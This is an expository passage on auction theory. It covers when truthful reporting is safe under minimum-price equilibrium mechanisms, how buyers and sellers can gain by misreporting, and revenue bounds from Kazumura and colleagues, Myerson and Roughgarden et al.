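3. The liar pays at most what it claimed *x* was worth, which is only slightly above the lowest price.

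The lying agent pretends to want only one object, and it understates how much it would pay rather than go without. Robles and colleagues show that, among mechanisms that always charge equilibrium prices, the lowest-price mechanism is the only one immune to the first kind of lie, and also the only one immune to the second. An agent can understate what it would pay without pretending to want only one object. In one of their examples, the highest prices are (7, 5), and the agent who gets *b* claims that it would pay at most 3 for *a* and 4 for *b*. The prices fall to (6, 4), and it pays 4 instead of 5.

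With quasilinear preferences, the lowest-price mechanism is not the only efficient mechanism immune to understatement, even if agents never lose by taking part and the seller never pays agents who get nothing. It is an open question whether it is the only such mechanism immune to single-object lies.

Truthful reporting can also be safe when the lowest prices are set above floors other than zero. Andersson and Svensson (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Allocation of Objects*, studied markets with any number of agents and objects in which sellers restrict the prices they will accept. Among mechanisms that charge acceptable equilibrium prices and sell as many objects as possible, a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each object has a fixed floor and the mechanism charges the lowest equilibrium prices above the floors.

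Truthful reporting is no longer safe if the seller replaces the separate floors with a rule that the two prices must add up to at least 6. Suppose agent 1 wants only *a*, agent 2 wants only *b*, and each would pay up to 4. At least one of them pays 3 or more. If agent 2 does, it can claim that *b* is worth only 2. The only acceptable prices at which both objects sell are then (4, 2), so agent 2 pays 2. If agent 1 pays 3 or more, it can do the same with *a*. Whatever prices the seller chooses, at least one agent can gain by understating its value, which can shift part of the required total to the other.

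### Sellers

In Demange and Gale's model, each object may have its own seller, who reports the lowest price it will accept. If the mechanism charges the lowest equilibrium prices above these floors, sellers, unlike buyers, can almost always gain by overstating them. In the three-agent example, the owner of *a* can raise its price from 5 to 8 by setting a floor of 8, and the price of *b* stays at 4. If the floor is 9.9, agent 1 would rather buy *b* unless it costs at least 5.9, so the price of *b* rises as well. If the owners of *a* and *b* set floors just below 10 and 7, respectively, they get nearly the highest equilibrium prices.

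Demange and Gale showed that sellers who set their price floors at the highest equilibrium prices have no reason, alone or as a group, to change them. In *The outcome of competitive equilibrium rules in buyer--seller markets*, Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor (2017) find that sellers can also bring about the equilibrium that is best for them when they report before buyers do.

Truthful reporting is safe for all buyers only if the mechanism charges the lowest equilibrium prices, and safe for all sellers only if it charges the highest. So if a market has more than one equilibrium price list, some buyer or seller can gain by lying under every equilibrium mechanism. *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment market* attributes this to the opposite interests of buyers and sellers over the equilibria.

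The conflict is less serious when a public agency sells the objects and everyone knows their value to the agency, as Wakabayashi and colleagues assume. The agency can then announce its price floors in advance. But if it sets them after reading the reports, an agent's report can again affect the price that agent pays, and truthful reporting is no longer safe.

### Whether larger markets remove the gain

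Tajika and Kazumura (2016), in *Non-manipulability of Walrasian mechanisms in economies with a large number of objects*, test the expectation that a single buyer has little influence on prices in a large market. They copy a market many times, and each copy adds the same agents and the same number of objects. The objects are identical, agents may want several, and all preferences are quasilinear.

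In one example, a market has two objects and two agents who each want up to two. The first agent values each object at 1, and the second agent values each at 2. The second agent gets both objects, and the highest equilibrium price is 2 per object, so it pays 4. If it claims to value each object at 1.5, it still gets both and pays 3. Even with a million copies of this market, one agent of the second type can lower the price to 1.5 for everyone, because the highest equilibrium price can't exceed the lowest value that any winner reports.

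With any number of copies of the three-agent market, the lowest equilibrium prices are also still (5, 4) and the highest are still (10, 7), so the limit on what an agent can gain by lying does not shrink. If one of many agents with values (10, 6) reports (6, 2), the highest equilibrium prices fall to (6, 5) for all copies. The liar gains 4, as before, but the seller now loses 6 for every copy of the market.

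Variety among the agents reduces the gain from misreporting, because the gap between the lowest and highest prices narrows when new agents have values between those of the winners and the losers. Copying a market exactly adds no new values, so the gap remains. For many kinds of large market, Azevedo and Budish (2015) showed that telling the truth is approximately optimal for an agent who considers every report by the others possible.

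Copying the market helps the lowest-price mechanism when agents want several objects and can lower the price of one by understating their interest in another. Tajika and Kazumura prove that no agent can gain by lying once the number of copies exceeds the largest number of objects that any agent gets in the original market. For each agent, there are then enough others with the same values to set the price without that agent.

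Adding objects without adding agents does not by itself remove the gain from lying. Some real markets have many more objects than agents. One American spectrum auction offered nearly 1,600 licences to 70 bidders. Suppose agent *i* values any positive number *x* of identical objects at 10*x* + 10, and agent *j* values them at 5*x* + 20. The lowest equilibrium price is 10, agent *j* takes one object and agent *i* takes the rest. If agent *i* reports 8*x* + 12, the price falls to 8 and the assignment stays the same. With 100 objects agent *i* saves 198, and with more objects it saves more. A second agent with the same values as *i* would prevent this by buying extra objects at any price below 10. In general, if no single agent values additional objects more than everyone else does, and there are enough objects, the lowest and highest equilibrium prices coincide and no agent can gain by lying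 under any equilibrium mechanism.

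## Why no mechanism with the five properties gives an agent less

Among mechanisms that charge equilibrium prices, only the one that charges the lowest ensures that no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences. A mechanism that does not charge equilibrium prices, such as one that offers each agent a personal price list, might still have the five properties. In 2020, Kazumura and colleagues proved that every mechanism with the five properties gives each agent a bundle it likes at least as much as its benchmark bundle, for every combination of preferences the agents might have. The result requires that there be more agents than objects and that the agents' possible preferences be varied enough.

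In the three-agent example, such a mechanism must give agent 1 a utility of at least 5 and agent 2 a utility of at least 3. The mechanism cannot pay anyone, so an agent without an object gets a utility of 0. Agents 1 and 2 must therefore both receive objects. Agent 1 pays at most 5 for *a* or 1 for *b*, and agent 2 pays at most 5 for *a* or 4 for *b*.

A mechanism that charges agent 1 a price of 6 for *a* may show no fault in this market, where both objects are sold, nobody loses by taking part, and nobody receives money. The proof shows that the same mechanism must violate one of the properties in some other market, where the agents have different preferences.

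The theorem covers only mechanisms without lotteries. Kazumura and colleagues do not know whether it extends to mechanisms that assign objects at random. They defend the restriction in their 2026 paper, arguing that sellers often prefer the simplicity and transparency of a sale without randomness.

### How varied the preferences must be

The required variety is defined using pairs of price lists. In the first list, one object has a positive price and all the others are free. In the second, every price is higher, by any amount. A family of preferences is rich if, for every such pair, it includes a preference with which an agent wants only the priced object at the first list and nothing at the second.

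Suppose *a* costs 5 and *b* is free, and the prices then rise to 5.10 and 0.10. An agent with quasilinear values of 5.05 for *a* and 0.01 for *b* wants only *a* at first and nothing afterwards. Similar values work for any other pair of lists, so the family of all quasilinear preferences is rich. So is any family that contains a rich one. Kazumura and colleagues name six rich families:

1. All quasilinear preferences.
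2. All classical preferences.
3. All preferences with non-negative income effects. If an agent is indifferent between a dearer object and a cheaper one, and both payments fall by the same amount, the agent likes the dearer object at least as much as the other.
4. All preferences with positive income effects. In the same situation, the agent strictly prefers the dearer object.
5. All preferences that combine fixed values with a loan, when the agent pays interest on anything beyond its cash.
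6. All single-peaked preferences. In a building with one flat per floor, each buyer has an ideal floor and, at equal prices, likes floors less the further they are from it.

A family with only finitely many quasilinear preferences is not rich, because it cannot contain a suitable preference for every pair of price lists. A family in which everyone ranks the objects in the same order is not rich either, however many preferences it has. If all buyers prefer higher floors at equal prices, nobody will pay for the second floor while the third is free. Buyers can also share a ranking of houses along a street with a station at one end. When the objects are identical, the family is not rich for a similar reason, since nobody pays for one copy while another is free.

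With identical objects, the guarantee can fail. Suppose three agents with fixed values each want one of two identical objects. The lowest equilibrium price is the lowest of the three values. Consider a mechanism in which agents 2 and 3 each face a price equal to the lower of the other two agents' values. Agent 1's price is set the same way, but it doubles if agents 2 and 3 report the same value. If the values are 10, 4 and 4, agent 1 pays 8 for one object and agent 2 or 3 pays 4 for the other. The benchmark price is 4, so agent 1 is worse off than with its benchmark bundle.

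This mechanism nevertheless has all five properties. No agent's report affects its own price, so no agent gains by misreporting. No agent pays more than its object is worth to it, and none receives money. Both objects are always assigned, to agents 2 and 3 if agent 1's value is below the doubled price, and otherwise to agent 1 and one of the other two. Agents with equal values always gain the same amount. For example, when agents 2 and 3 tie below agent 1 and only one of them buys, that agent pays exactly its value, so neither gains anything.

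### The price of an object that somebody else favours

The proof for rich families relies on agents that favour one object. An agent favours object *a* at price *t* if it wants only *a* when *a* costs *t* and everything else is free. Such an agent would have to be paid to accept another object, or nothing, instead of *a* at price *t*. Agent 2 in the example, with values (8, 7), favours *a* at every price below 1.

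Under a mechanism with the five properties, an agent who receives an object that another agent favours at *t* must pay more than *t*. Suppose instead that Ann receives *a*, which Bob favours at *t*, and pays *t* or less.

1. Bob also favours *a* at Ann's payment, since a lower price makes *a* only more attractive.
2. Now replace Ann's preferences with Bob's. Ann could still get her old bundle by reporting her old preferences, so strategy-proofness requires that she likes her new bundle at least as much. With Bob's preferences she would accept a different object, or nothing, only if she also received money, and the mechanism pays nobody. She therefore still gets *a*.
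3. Ann's payment is also the same as before. If it had changed, she would do better by reporting whichever of the two preferences gave her the lower price.
4. Ann and Bob now have identical preferences, so equal treatment requires that Bob be as well off as Ann, who has *a* at her old price. But Bob does not have *a*, so he could be that well off only if the mechanism paid him, which it does not. The assumption that Ann pays *t* or less must be false.

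In the three-agent example, this directly shows only that any other agent who gets *a* pays at least 1, because agent 2 favours *a* at every price below 1. To get from this bound to the benchmark, the proof changes the agents' preferences one at a time.

### From one disappointed agent to one too many

Suppose that, in some market, a mechanism with the five properties leaves agent 1 worse off than its benchmark bundle would, and let that bundle be object *x* at price *p*. The bundle must contain an object, because if it were "nothing for 0", agent 1 would do better to stay out of the mechanism.

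1. Let agent 1 report a preference that favours *x* at *p*, but with which it would pay only slightly more than *p* for *x* and next to nothing for anything else. A rich family always contains one. "Slightly more" must be so little that, with its true preferences, agent 1 would still rather have *x* at that payment than what it gets by telling the truth. "Next to nothing" must be less than the lowest benchmark price.
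2. Since the mechanism wastes nothing, somebody gets *x*. It cannot be agent 1. According to its report, agent 1 would not pay more than slightly above *p*, so the mechanism could not charge it more, and the false report would then make it truly better off.
3. Another agent therefore gets *x*. Call it agent 2. It must pay more than *p*, because agent 1 now favours *x* at *p*.
4. Agent 2 is therefore also worse off than with its own benchmark bundle. At the minimum equilibrium prices, agent 2 likes that bundle at least as much as *x* for *p*, so it likes the bundle better than *x* for more than *p*. Its benchmark bundle must also contain an object, *y*.
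5. Let agent 2 now report a preference that favours *y* at its benchmark price, with the same small margins. Somebody gets *y*, but it cannot be agent 2, for the same reason that agent 1 could not get *x*. It cannot be agent 1 either. Whoever gets *y* must pay more than its benchmark price, and agent 1 now offers next to nothing for it.
6. A new agent, agent 3, must therefore get *y* at more than its benchmark price, and is also worse off than with its benchmark bundle.

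Each round adds another agent whose benchmark bundle contains an object. After *n* rounds, all *n* agents would hold different objects at the minimum equilibrium prices, but there are fewer than *n* objects. So the first agent cannot be worse off than with its benchmark bundle.

In the three-agent example, agent 1's benchmark bundle is *a* for 5. The same steps show what goes wrong if a mechanism charges it 6 instead. Suppose agent 1 reports (5.2, 0.1) instead of (10, 6). If it still got *a*, it would pay at most 5.2, so it would gain by lying. Someone else must therefore buy *a* for more than 5. Agent 3 values *a* at only 3, so the buyer is agent 2. Suppose agent 2 pays 6, which leaves it a utility of 2 instead of its benchmark 3.

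Now suppose agent 2 reports (0.1, 4.2) instead of (8, 7). If it got *b*, it would pay at most 4.2 and have a true utility of at least 2.8, so it would gain from this lie too. Any other agent who got *b* would have to pay more than 4, because agent 2 now prefers *b* at a price of 4. Agents 1 and 3 report values of only 0.1 and 4 for *b*, so neither can get it. A mechanism that charges agent 2 a price of 6 therefore either leaves *b* unassigned in this last market or has already violated another property. The same argument works for any other price above 5, with a reported value for *b* close enough to 4.

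The proof uses all five properties, but it assumes only that the benchmark prices are positive and clear the market. It would therefore work for any equilibrium prices. The minimum prices give the strongest result because every agent is at least as well off under them as under any other equilibrium prices.

The proof also never assumes that the mechanism is efficient. Morimoto and Serizawa had earlier characterized the minimum-price mechanism with a shorter list of properties, but that list included Pareto efficiency, and their proof depended on it. Kazumura and colleagues point out that one cannot prove efficiency first and then derive the payments from the assignment, because with income effects the assignment does not determine the payments. Even with quasilinear preferences, where it does, it is not obvious that the other properties and the highest revenue together make a mechanism efficient.

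### The most that a seller can earn

The guarantee for agents also limits the seller's revenue. Suppose a mechanism with the five properties gives an agent some object at some payment. The agent likes this bundle at least as much as its benchmark bundle, which it likes at least as much as the same object at its minimum equilibrium price. The agent therefore pays at most that price. Agents without an object pay nothing, because they would otherwise be better off staying out. So the seller earns no more than the sum of the minimum equilibrium prices, which is what the minimum-price mechanism earns.

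In the three-agent example, nobody pays more than 5 for *a* or 4 for *b*, so the seller earns at most 9. If the mechanism gave *b* to agent 1 and *a* to agent 2, the seller could earn at most 1 from agent 1 and 5 from agent 2, a total of 6.

One mechanism rarely earns at least as much as its rivals in every market. For example, in a second-price auction of a single object with a reserve price of 6, the seller earns 6 if the two bidders' values are 10 and 4, but nothing if they are 5 and 4. Without the reserve price, the seller earns 4 in both cases. The minimum-price mechanism does earn at least as much in every market as any other mechanism with the five properties, so it also earns at least as much on average, whatever the seller believes about the agents' preferences.

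The minimum-price mechanism is the only mechanism with the five properties that always reaches the revenue ceiling. If another one gives some agent an object outside its demand set at the minimum equilibrium prices, that agent must pay strictly less than the object's minimum equilibrium price, because at that price the object would be worse for the agent than its benchmark bundle. No other agent pays more than the minimum equilibrium price for its object, so the seller earns less. A seller who maximizes revenue among mechanisms with the five properties therefore chooses the minimum-price mechanism, which is Pareto efficient. Kazumura and colleagues thus derive efficiency without assuming it. Other mechanisms may also have the five properties but earn less, since they can give agents more than the benchmark.

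The ceiling on the seller's revenue holds only if truth-telling is best for each bidder whatever the others report. If truth-telling only has to be best on average, given what each bidder expects of the others, a seller can earn more than the ceiling in some markets by using an adapted first-price auction.

Sakai and Serizawa (2023), in *Strategy-proof mechanism design with non-quasi-linear preferences*, extended the revenue result to markets with any number of agents and objects. If there are more objects than agents, some object must remain unassigned, so they replaced no wastage with the weaker condition that no agent would rather have an unassigned object for free than what it receives. In Demange and Gale's market with two buyers and two objects, the minimum equilibrium prices are zero, so no mechanism with the modified list of properties can raise any revenue there.

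### Allowing subsidies up to a limit

The seller may want to pay some agents, for instance to attract more bidders. Kazumura and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in which individual payments may be negative. It replaces no subsidy with a condition called no bankruptcy, which requires that the seller's total loss never exceed a fixed limit that is the same for every market. A mechanism that pays every participant 1 meets this condition, because its loss never exceeds the number of agents.

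The theorem then holds if the family contains all preferences with positive income effects. The minimum-price mechanism again earns the most in every market, and is the only mechanism that does.

The proof needs agents with a stronger preference for their favourite object. Such an agent would accept something else instead of "*a* for *t*" only if paid more money than the seller could ever recover. Suppose there are three agents, none of whom would pay more than 10 for any object, and the seller's loss may not exceed 20. The required sum is then 3 × 10 + 20 = 50.

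Suppose Ann gets *a* for *t* or less and Bob prefers *a* this strongly. If Ann reports Bob's preferences instead, strategy-proofness and equal treatment require that both be at least as well off, under those preferences, as with *a* at Ann's old payment. Only one of them can have *a*, so the other must receive more than 50 from the seller. The remaining two agents pay at most 10 each, so the seller loses more than 30, which exceeds the limit of 20. Ann must therefore pay more than *t*, and the argument using the chain of disappointed agents continues as before.

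The chain requires agents who would need a large payment to give up their favourite object at price *t*, but who would pay only slightly more than *t* for it. Agents can meet both requirements only if their preferences have income effects. For example, suppose an agent values *a* at 1,005, has 5 in cash and must repay 10,000 for every 1 it borrows. If *a* costs 5, buying it gives the agent a utility of 1,000. If *a* costs 5.10, the agent has to borrow 0.10 and repay 1,000, so its utility is 0. The agent would therefore pay at most 5.10 for *a*, but would need at least 1,000 to give up buying it for 5. A quasilinear agent who would also pay at most 5.10 would need only 0.10.

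### What a seller gives up on average

A seller can earn more than the ceiling by dropping some of the five properties, and how much more depends on what the seller knows about the bidders. Economists usually assume that the seller knows how likely each value is and looks for the mechanism with the highest expected revenue.

For a single object and quasilinear bidders, Roger Myerson solved this problem in 1981. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most *v*, and let *f*(*v*) be the density at *v*. The bidder's virtual value is

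*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*).

The expected revenue of the best mechanism equals the expected virtual value of the winner. The seller should therefore give the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if all virtual values are negative. If bidders draw their values independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, a bidder with value *v* has virtual value 2*v* − 10, which is negative when *v* is below 5. The best mechanism is then a second-price auction with a reserve price of 5.

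| Bidders | Expected revenue without a reserve price | Expected revenue with a reserve price of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4.17 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 6.13 |

If the seller must always sell the object, it is still best to sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value. When all bidders draw from the same distribution and virtual values rise with values, this is the bidder with the highest value, and the best mechanism is the second-price auction without a reserve price. Kazumura and colleagues present their theorem as a generalisation of this result to several objects and income effects, without any dependence on what the seller believes about the bidders. But the theorem requires equal treatment and no subsidy, excludes lotteries, and requires that no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

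With several different objects, the comparison is harder, because the best mechanism itself is so difficult to find. Kazumura and colleagues note that the problem becomes intractable even for one buyer who wants one of two objects and whose values are uniformly distributed. Roughgarden, Talgam-Cohen and Yan, in *Robust Auctions for Revenue via Enhanced Competition*, compared the VCG mechanism with the unknown best mechanism without having to find it. Since the VCG payments are the minimum equilibrium prices, their results apply to the minimum-price mechanism. They assume the following:

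1. Bidders have quasilinear preferences and each want one object.
2. For each object, all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. Different objects may have different distributions, and all draws are independent, including one bidder's draws for different objects.
3. Every distribution is regular, which means that the virtual value never falls as the value rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are regular.
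4. The best mechanism is the one with the highest expected revenue among all mechanisms without lotteries in which each bidder does best to take part and report truthfully. Its designer knows the distributions, may withhold objects and may treat bidders differently.

Under these assumptions, the minimum-price mechanism earns at least (*n* − *m*)/*n* of the best expected revenue when the number of bidders, *n*, is at least twice the number of objects, *m*. The bound is three quarters with 20 bidders and 5 objects, and one half with 10 bidders and 5 objects. Kazumura and colleagues combine it with their own theorem to show that, when there are at least twice as many agents as objects, a seller who chooses the best mechanism with no wastage, equal treatment and no subsidy gives up at most half of the best expected revenue. The actual loss can be much smaller. With two bidders for one object,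 the bound is one half, but the loss in the table is only a fifth. With ten bidders, the loss is about a hundredth of one per cent.

### Extra bidders instead of a better mechanism

The bound follows from comparing the gain from a better mechanism with the gain from more bidders. For a single object, Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that a second-price auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much on average as the best mechanism without that bidder. In the table, each number in the second column is higher than the number in the third column one row above. Roughgarden and colleagues proved that for *m* different objects, *m* extra bidders are enough. A travel website with 5 hotel rooms and 20 interested guests would earn at least as much on average by attracting 5 more guests as by learning exactly how the guests' values are distributed and designing the best mechanism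 for them.

The proof begins with an upper limit on the revenue any mechanism can earn from the original *n* bidders. It replaces each bidder with *m* stand-ins, each interested in a different object. The stand-ins compete with one another, so the best revenue does not fall. The proof then allows several stand-ins of the same bidder to win, which cannot lower the best revenue either. This leaves *m* separate sales with *n* bidders each. By Bulow and Klemperer's theorem, the best revenue from each sale is at most that of a second-price auction with *n* + 1 bidders, whose revenue is the second-highest of *n* + 1 values.

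We still have to show that the minimum-price mechanism with *n* + *m* bidders earns at least this much from each object. In that mechanism, *n* bidders get nothing. The price of each object is at least the value that any of them places on it, because otherwise that bidder would want to buy it. But these bidders tend to have low values, so we cannot treat their values as fresh draws from the distribution.

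Roughgarden and colleagues avoid this problem by taking one object off the market and assigning the others optimally, which leaves *n* + 1 bidders with nothing. Their values for the missing object played no part in the assignment, so these values are fresh draws. When the object returns to the market, all the previous winners still get something and only one more bidder wins, so at least one of the two leftover bidders who value the object most still gets nothing. The object's price is at least that bidder's value for it, which is at least the second-highest of the *n* + 1 fresh draws. Summing this bound over all the objects completes the proof.

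The bound for a market without extra bidders takes two more steps. If *m* of the *n* bidders are removed, the best expected revenue from the rest is at least (*n* − *m*)/*n* of the best from all *n*, because the seller could run the best mechanism for *n* bidders with suitable made-up reports for the absent ones and still collect the others' share. Adding the *m* bidders back provides the extra bidders in the theorem, so the minimum-price mechanism with all *n* bidders earns at least the best expected revenue from *n* − *m* bidders, and therefore at least (*n* − *m*)/*n* of the best from all *n*.

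The same reasoning works whenever there are more bidders than objects, but the bound is weak when the numbers are close. With 10 bidders and 9 objects, it is only a tenth. Roughgarden and colleagues suggest limiting the number of objects sold to half the number of bidders and using the VCG mechanism to choose which ones to sell. With equal numbers of bidders and objects, this earns at least a quarter of the best expected revenue. Leaving objects unsold violates the no-wastage requirement, so this is an option only for a seller who can withhold them.

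### Where the comparison breaks down

Without regular distributions, no bound of this kind is possible. Suppose a seller has one object and 100 bidders, each of whom values it at a large sum *z* with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and at almost nothing otherwise. A seller who knows this and sets a price of *z* finds a buyer about 1% of the time, so the expected revenue is about *z*/100. A second-price auction earns *z* only if at least two bidders have the high value, which happens about once in 20,000 auctions, so its expected revenue is about 200 times smaller.

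The bidders must also be alike from the seller's point of view. Suppose one bidder's value for a single object lies between 90 and 100, another's lies between 0 and 10, and the seller knows which bidder is which. The seller can always sell the object to the first bidder for 90, while a second-price auction never earns more than 10. A similar imbalance could arise when an incumbent phone company bids against a newcomer.

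The bound also does not cover income effects. With income effects, a seller still knows that no other mechanism with the five properties earns more than the minimum-price mechanism, but not how much more it could earn by giving up some of those properties.

One defence of no wastage is that governments often fail to stick to their reserve prices. But Kazumura and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Vasiliki Skreta, which models a seller who has a single object and a limited number of periods in which to sell it, and who cannot commit to future sales. To maximise revenue, the seller still sets reserve prices, and may keep the object even in the last period.

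## When the lowest prices are the only answer

A mechanism with the five properties never leaves an agent worse off than the agent's benchmark bundle would, but it could leave an agent better off. The guarantee alone does not rule out selling *a* to agent 1 for 4.50 in the three-agent example. If no mechanism with the five properties could leave an agent better off, the minimum-price mechanism would be the only one, and each agent would be exactly as well off as with its benchmark bundle. Whether this holds depends on which preferences the agents may have and on whether the seller also requires Pareto efficiency.

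### Insisting on efficiency

With quasilinear preferences, efficiency settles the matter. Consider a mechanism that is strategy-proof, individually rational and always Pareto efficient, and that never pays an agent who gets nothing. Strategy-proofness means that agent 2 faces a price list that its own report cannot change, and gets whatever it likes best on that list. Keep the reports of agents 1 and 3 as they are, at (10, 6) and (3, 4), and let agent 2's values vary. The best total value is then

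- 14 if agent 2 gets nothing,
- 10 plus agent 2's value for *b* if it gets *b*,
- 6 plus agent 2's value for *a* if it gets *a*.

An efficient mechanism must choose the largest of these. If agent 2 cares only about *b*, it must get *b* when it values *b* above 4, and nothing when it values *b* below 4. So *b* must cost agent 2 exactly 4 more than getting nothing. If the difference were 3.50 and agent 2 valued *b* at 3.80, it could gain 0.30 by claiming a value of 5 and getting *b*. By the same reasoning, *a* must cost exactly 8 more than nothing. If agent 2 gets nothing, it pays 0, because individual rationality rules out a positive payment and the ban on paying losers rules out a negative one. Agent 2 therefore faces prices of 8 for *a*, 4 for *b* and 0 for nothing, the same as under the minimum-price mechanism.

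Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that, with quasilinear preferences, every strategy-proof and efficient mechanism charges each agent its VCG payment plus an amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. Morimoto and Serizawa explain that individual rationality and no subsidy for losers then make that amount zero.

This argument does not apply when there are income effects, because the efficient assignment then depends on what the agents pay. Charging an agent an amount that depends only on the others' reports can also give those others a reason to misreport. In an example of Morimoto and Serizawa, two agents want one object, and agent 2 must pay an entry fee equal to agent 1's reported value. With quasilinear preferences, the fee would not change what agent 2 is willing to pay for the object. But suppose that agent 2 would pay 2 for the object after a fee of 4, and only 1 after a fee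 of 7. If agent 1's true value is 4, it gets the object for 2 by reporting truthfully and for 1 by claiming a value of 7.

Morimoto and Serizawa nevertheless proved that only the minimum-price mechanism has the same four properties when agents may have any classical preferences and outnumber the objects. Yu Zhou and Serizawa later found that this remains true when all agents rank the objects in the same order at equal prices. Nobody has shown whether every strategy-proof and efficient mechanism is a minimum-price mechanism with fixed entry fees or participation payments.

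### Insisting on fairness instead

Public sellers often have to justify the fairness of a sale rather than its efficiency. One strict standard of fairness is no envy, which means that no agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own. Suppose that a mechanism satisfies no envy and the four properties other than equal treatment, which no envy implies. If each object's price is the amount its holder pays, then no agent would rather have another object at its price or no object at all, and agents without an object pay nothing. These are therefore equilibrium prices. The minimum-price mechanism is the only strategy-proof mechanism that always charges equilibrium prices, so the mechanism must be the minimum-price mechanism.

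Equal treatment of equals is much weaker, but it is still enough for a single object. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4, and a mechanism with the five properties sells it to the highest bidder for 5. If that bidder's value were 7 instead, it would still buy for 5 and gain 2, while the other bidder with a value of 7 would gain nothing. This violates equal treatment, so a winner always pays at least the highest of the other bidders' values. It can't pay more either. If the price were 8, the first bidder would not buy if its value were 7.50, so another bidder would have to. That bidder would pay at least 7.50, which is more than the painting is worth to it.

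With several objects, two agents with identical preferences may both receive an object, so this argument fails. In February 2026, Kazumura and colleagues proved that the minimum-price mechanism is still the only one that satisfies the five properties if agents may have any classical preferences. Their proof changes the agents' preferences step by step until two agents have the same ones.

Suppose three agents would each pay up to 10 for either *a* or *b* rather than go without. The lowest equilibrium prices are (10, 10), because all three would want an object if either price were lower. If the agents had quasilinear preferences, those preferences would be identical. One agent must go without and gain nothing, so by equal treatment nobody would gain anything, and both buyers would pay 10. But with income effects, the three agents may rank bundles differently when payments are lower. Suppose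 they do, and a mechanism with the five properties sells *a* to agent 1 for 8.

The proof replaces agent 1's preferences with new ones, under which the bundles in each row are equally good:

| Agent 1's new preferences | *a* | *b* | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as "*a* for 8" | pays 8 | receives 1 | receives 2 |
| As good as "nothing for 0" | pays 8.10 | pays 11 | pays 0 |

1. Agent 1's new preferences favour *a* at a price of 8. As in the proof of the guarantee, an agent who switches to such preferences keeps its object and its payment, so agent 1 still gets *a* for 8.
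2. Somebody else must get *b*. Say it is agent 2, who pays 9. Now give agent 2 new preferences of the same kind, with the objects exchanged. It would give up "*b* for 9" only for money, and rather than go without it would pay up to 9.10 for *b* or 11 for *a*. Agent 2 still gets *b* for 9.
3. The lowest equilibrium prices are still (10, 10), but agent 1's benchmark bundle is now *b* for 10, which it prefers to nothing. The mechanism therefore cannot leave agent 1 with nothing. Since agent 2 has *b*, agent 1 must get *a*, for which it pays at most 8.10. Agent 3 gets nothing.
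4. Now replace agent 1's preferences with a copy of agent 3's. Agent 1 could still get *a* for at most 8.10 by reporting as before, and with agent 3's preferences it likes this better than nothing. It must therefore end up better off than with nothing, which requires an object. By equal treatment, agent 3 must be equally well off, so it must also get an object. That leaves nothing for agent 2.
5. The lowest equilibrium prices are (10, 10) once more, and agent 2's benchmark bundle is *a* for 10, which it prefers to nothing. The mechanism has left agent 2 worse off than its benchmark, which is impossible. It therefore cannot have sold *a* for 8.

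The fourth step works only if an agent with unchanged preferences envies one whose preferences have changed. Such a pair is easy to find in the example, which has only three agents and two objects. In a general market, finding one takes ten of the proof's eleven steps, and Kazumura and colleagues acknowledge that they have no intuitive explanation of the result.

One consequence is that, if agents may have any classical preferences, a strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism that pays no subsidies is Pareto efficient exactly when it wastes nothing and treats equals equally. A government that sells land through such a mechanism, with no waste and equal treatment, would therefore not need to require efficiency separately.

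The theorem's weak point is the range of preferences it assumes. Agent 1's new preferences are peculiar, since paying 0.10 more for *a* hurts it as much as paying 12 more for *b*. They are also the reverse of what a loan produces. Agent 1 is indifferent between *a* for 8.10 and *b* for 11, but if both payments fall by 0.10, it strongly prefers *a*, whereas a borrower would lean towards *b*, the more expensive object. Kazumura and colleagues think it reasonable to allow such preferences if the seller knows nothing about the bidders' income effects. The theorem doesn't apply if the seller is sure that bidders differ only in their values, cash and loans, and other mechanisms exist in that case.

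### Discounts that no agent can give itself

Kazumura and colleagues constructed such mechanisms for preferences with non-negative income effects, which include all loans of the usual kind. The simplest has four agents and two objects. Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 each regard *a* and *b* as equally valuable, and must repay 2 for every 1 they borrow:

| | Worth of either object | Cash | Cost of paying 6 | Utility at a price of 4 | Utility at a price of 6 |
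|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The three agents have different preferences, but each would pay at most 6 for either object, and each is indifferent between the objects when both cost 4. The lowest equilibrium prices are (6, 6) whatever agent 4's preferences are, because if either price were lower, all three agents would want an object and there are only two.

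The mechanism charges the minimum equilibrium prices, with one exception. If the other three agents have exactly the preferences in the table, an agent may buy either object for 4. Suppose agent 4 values (*a*, *b*) at (9, 7). Its benchmark bundle is *a* for 6, which would give it a utility of 3. Under the mechanism it buys *a* for 4 and has a utility of 5. One of the other agents buys *b* for 6 and gains nothing, just as it would at the minimum equilibrium prices.

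Agents still cannot gain by misreporting. Whether agent 4 gets the discount depends only on what the others report. If it gets the discount, it faces fixed prices of 4, and reporting truthfully is best at those prices. If not, it faces the minimum equilibrium prices, where reporting truthfully is also best. Agent 3 could get agent 4 the discount by misreporting, but agent 3 would still get only what the minimum equilibrium prices allow.

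The conditions at prices of 6 and 4 keep the objects from running out. If agent 4 values (*a*, *b*) at (5, 1), it buys nothing at 6 but buys *a* at 4. The seller can sell it *a* because the other agents are indifferent between nothing and an object for 6. If agent 4 instead has the same preferences as agent 3, each of them faces the three sets of preferences in the table, so both get the discount. Equal treatment requires that they be equally well off. They are indifferent between *a* and *b* at 4, so the seller can give one object to each. No more than two agents can have the discount at once, since the three sets of preferences in the table are all different.

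The mechanism thus has all five properties, but it is not efficient. When agent 4, who values *a* at 5, buys it for 4, another agent who would have paid 6 gets nothing. If that agent bought *a* for 6 and the seller paid 1 to agent 4 to go without, all the agents would be as well off as before and the seller would earn 5 from *a* instead of 4.

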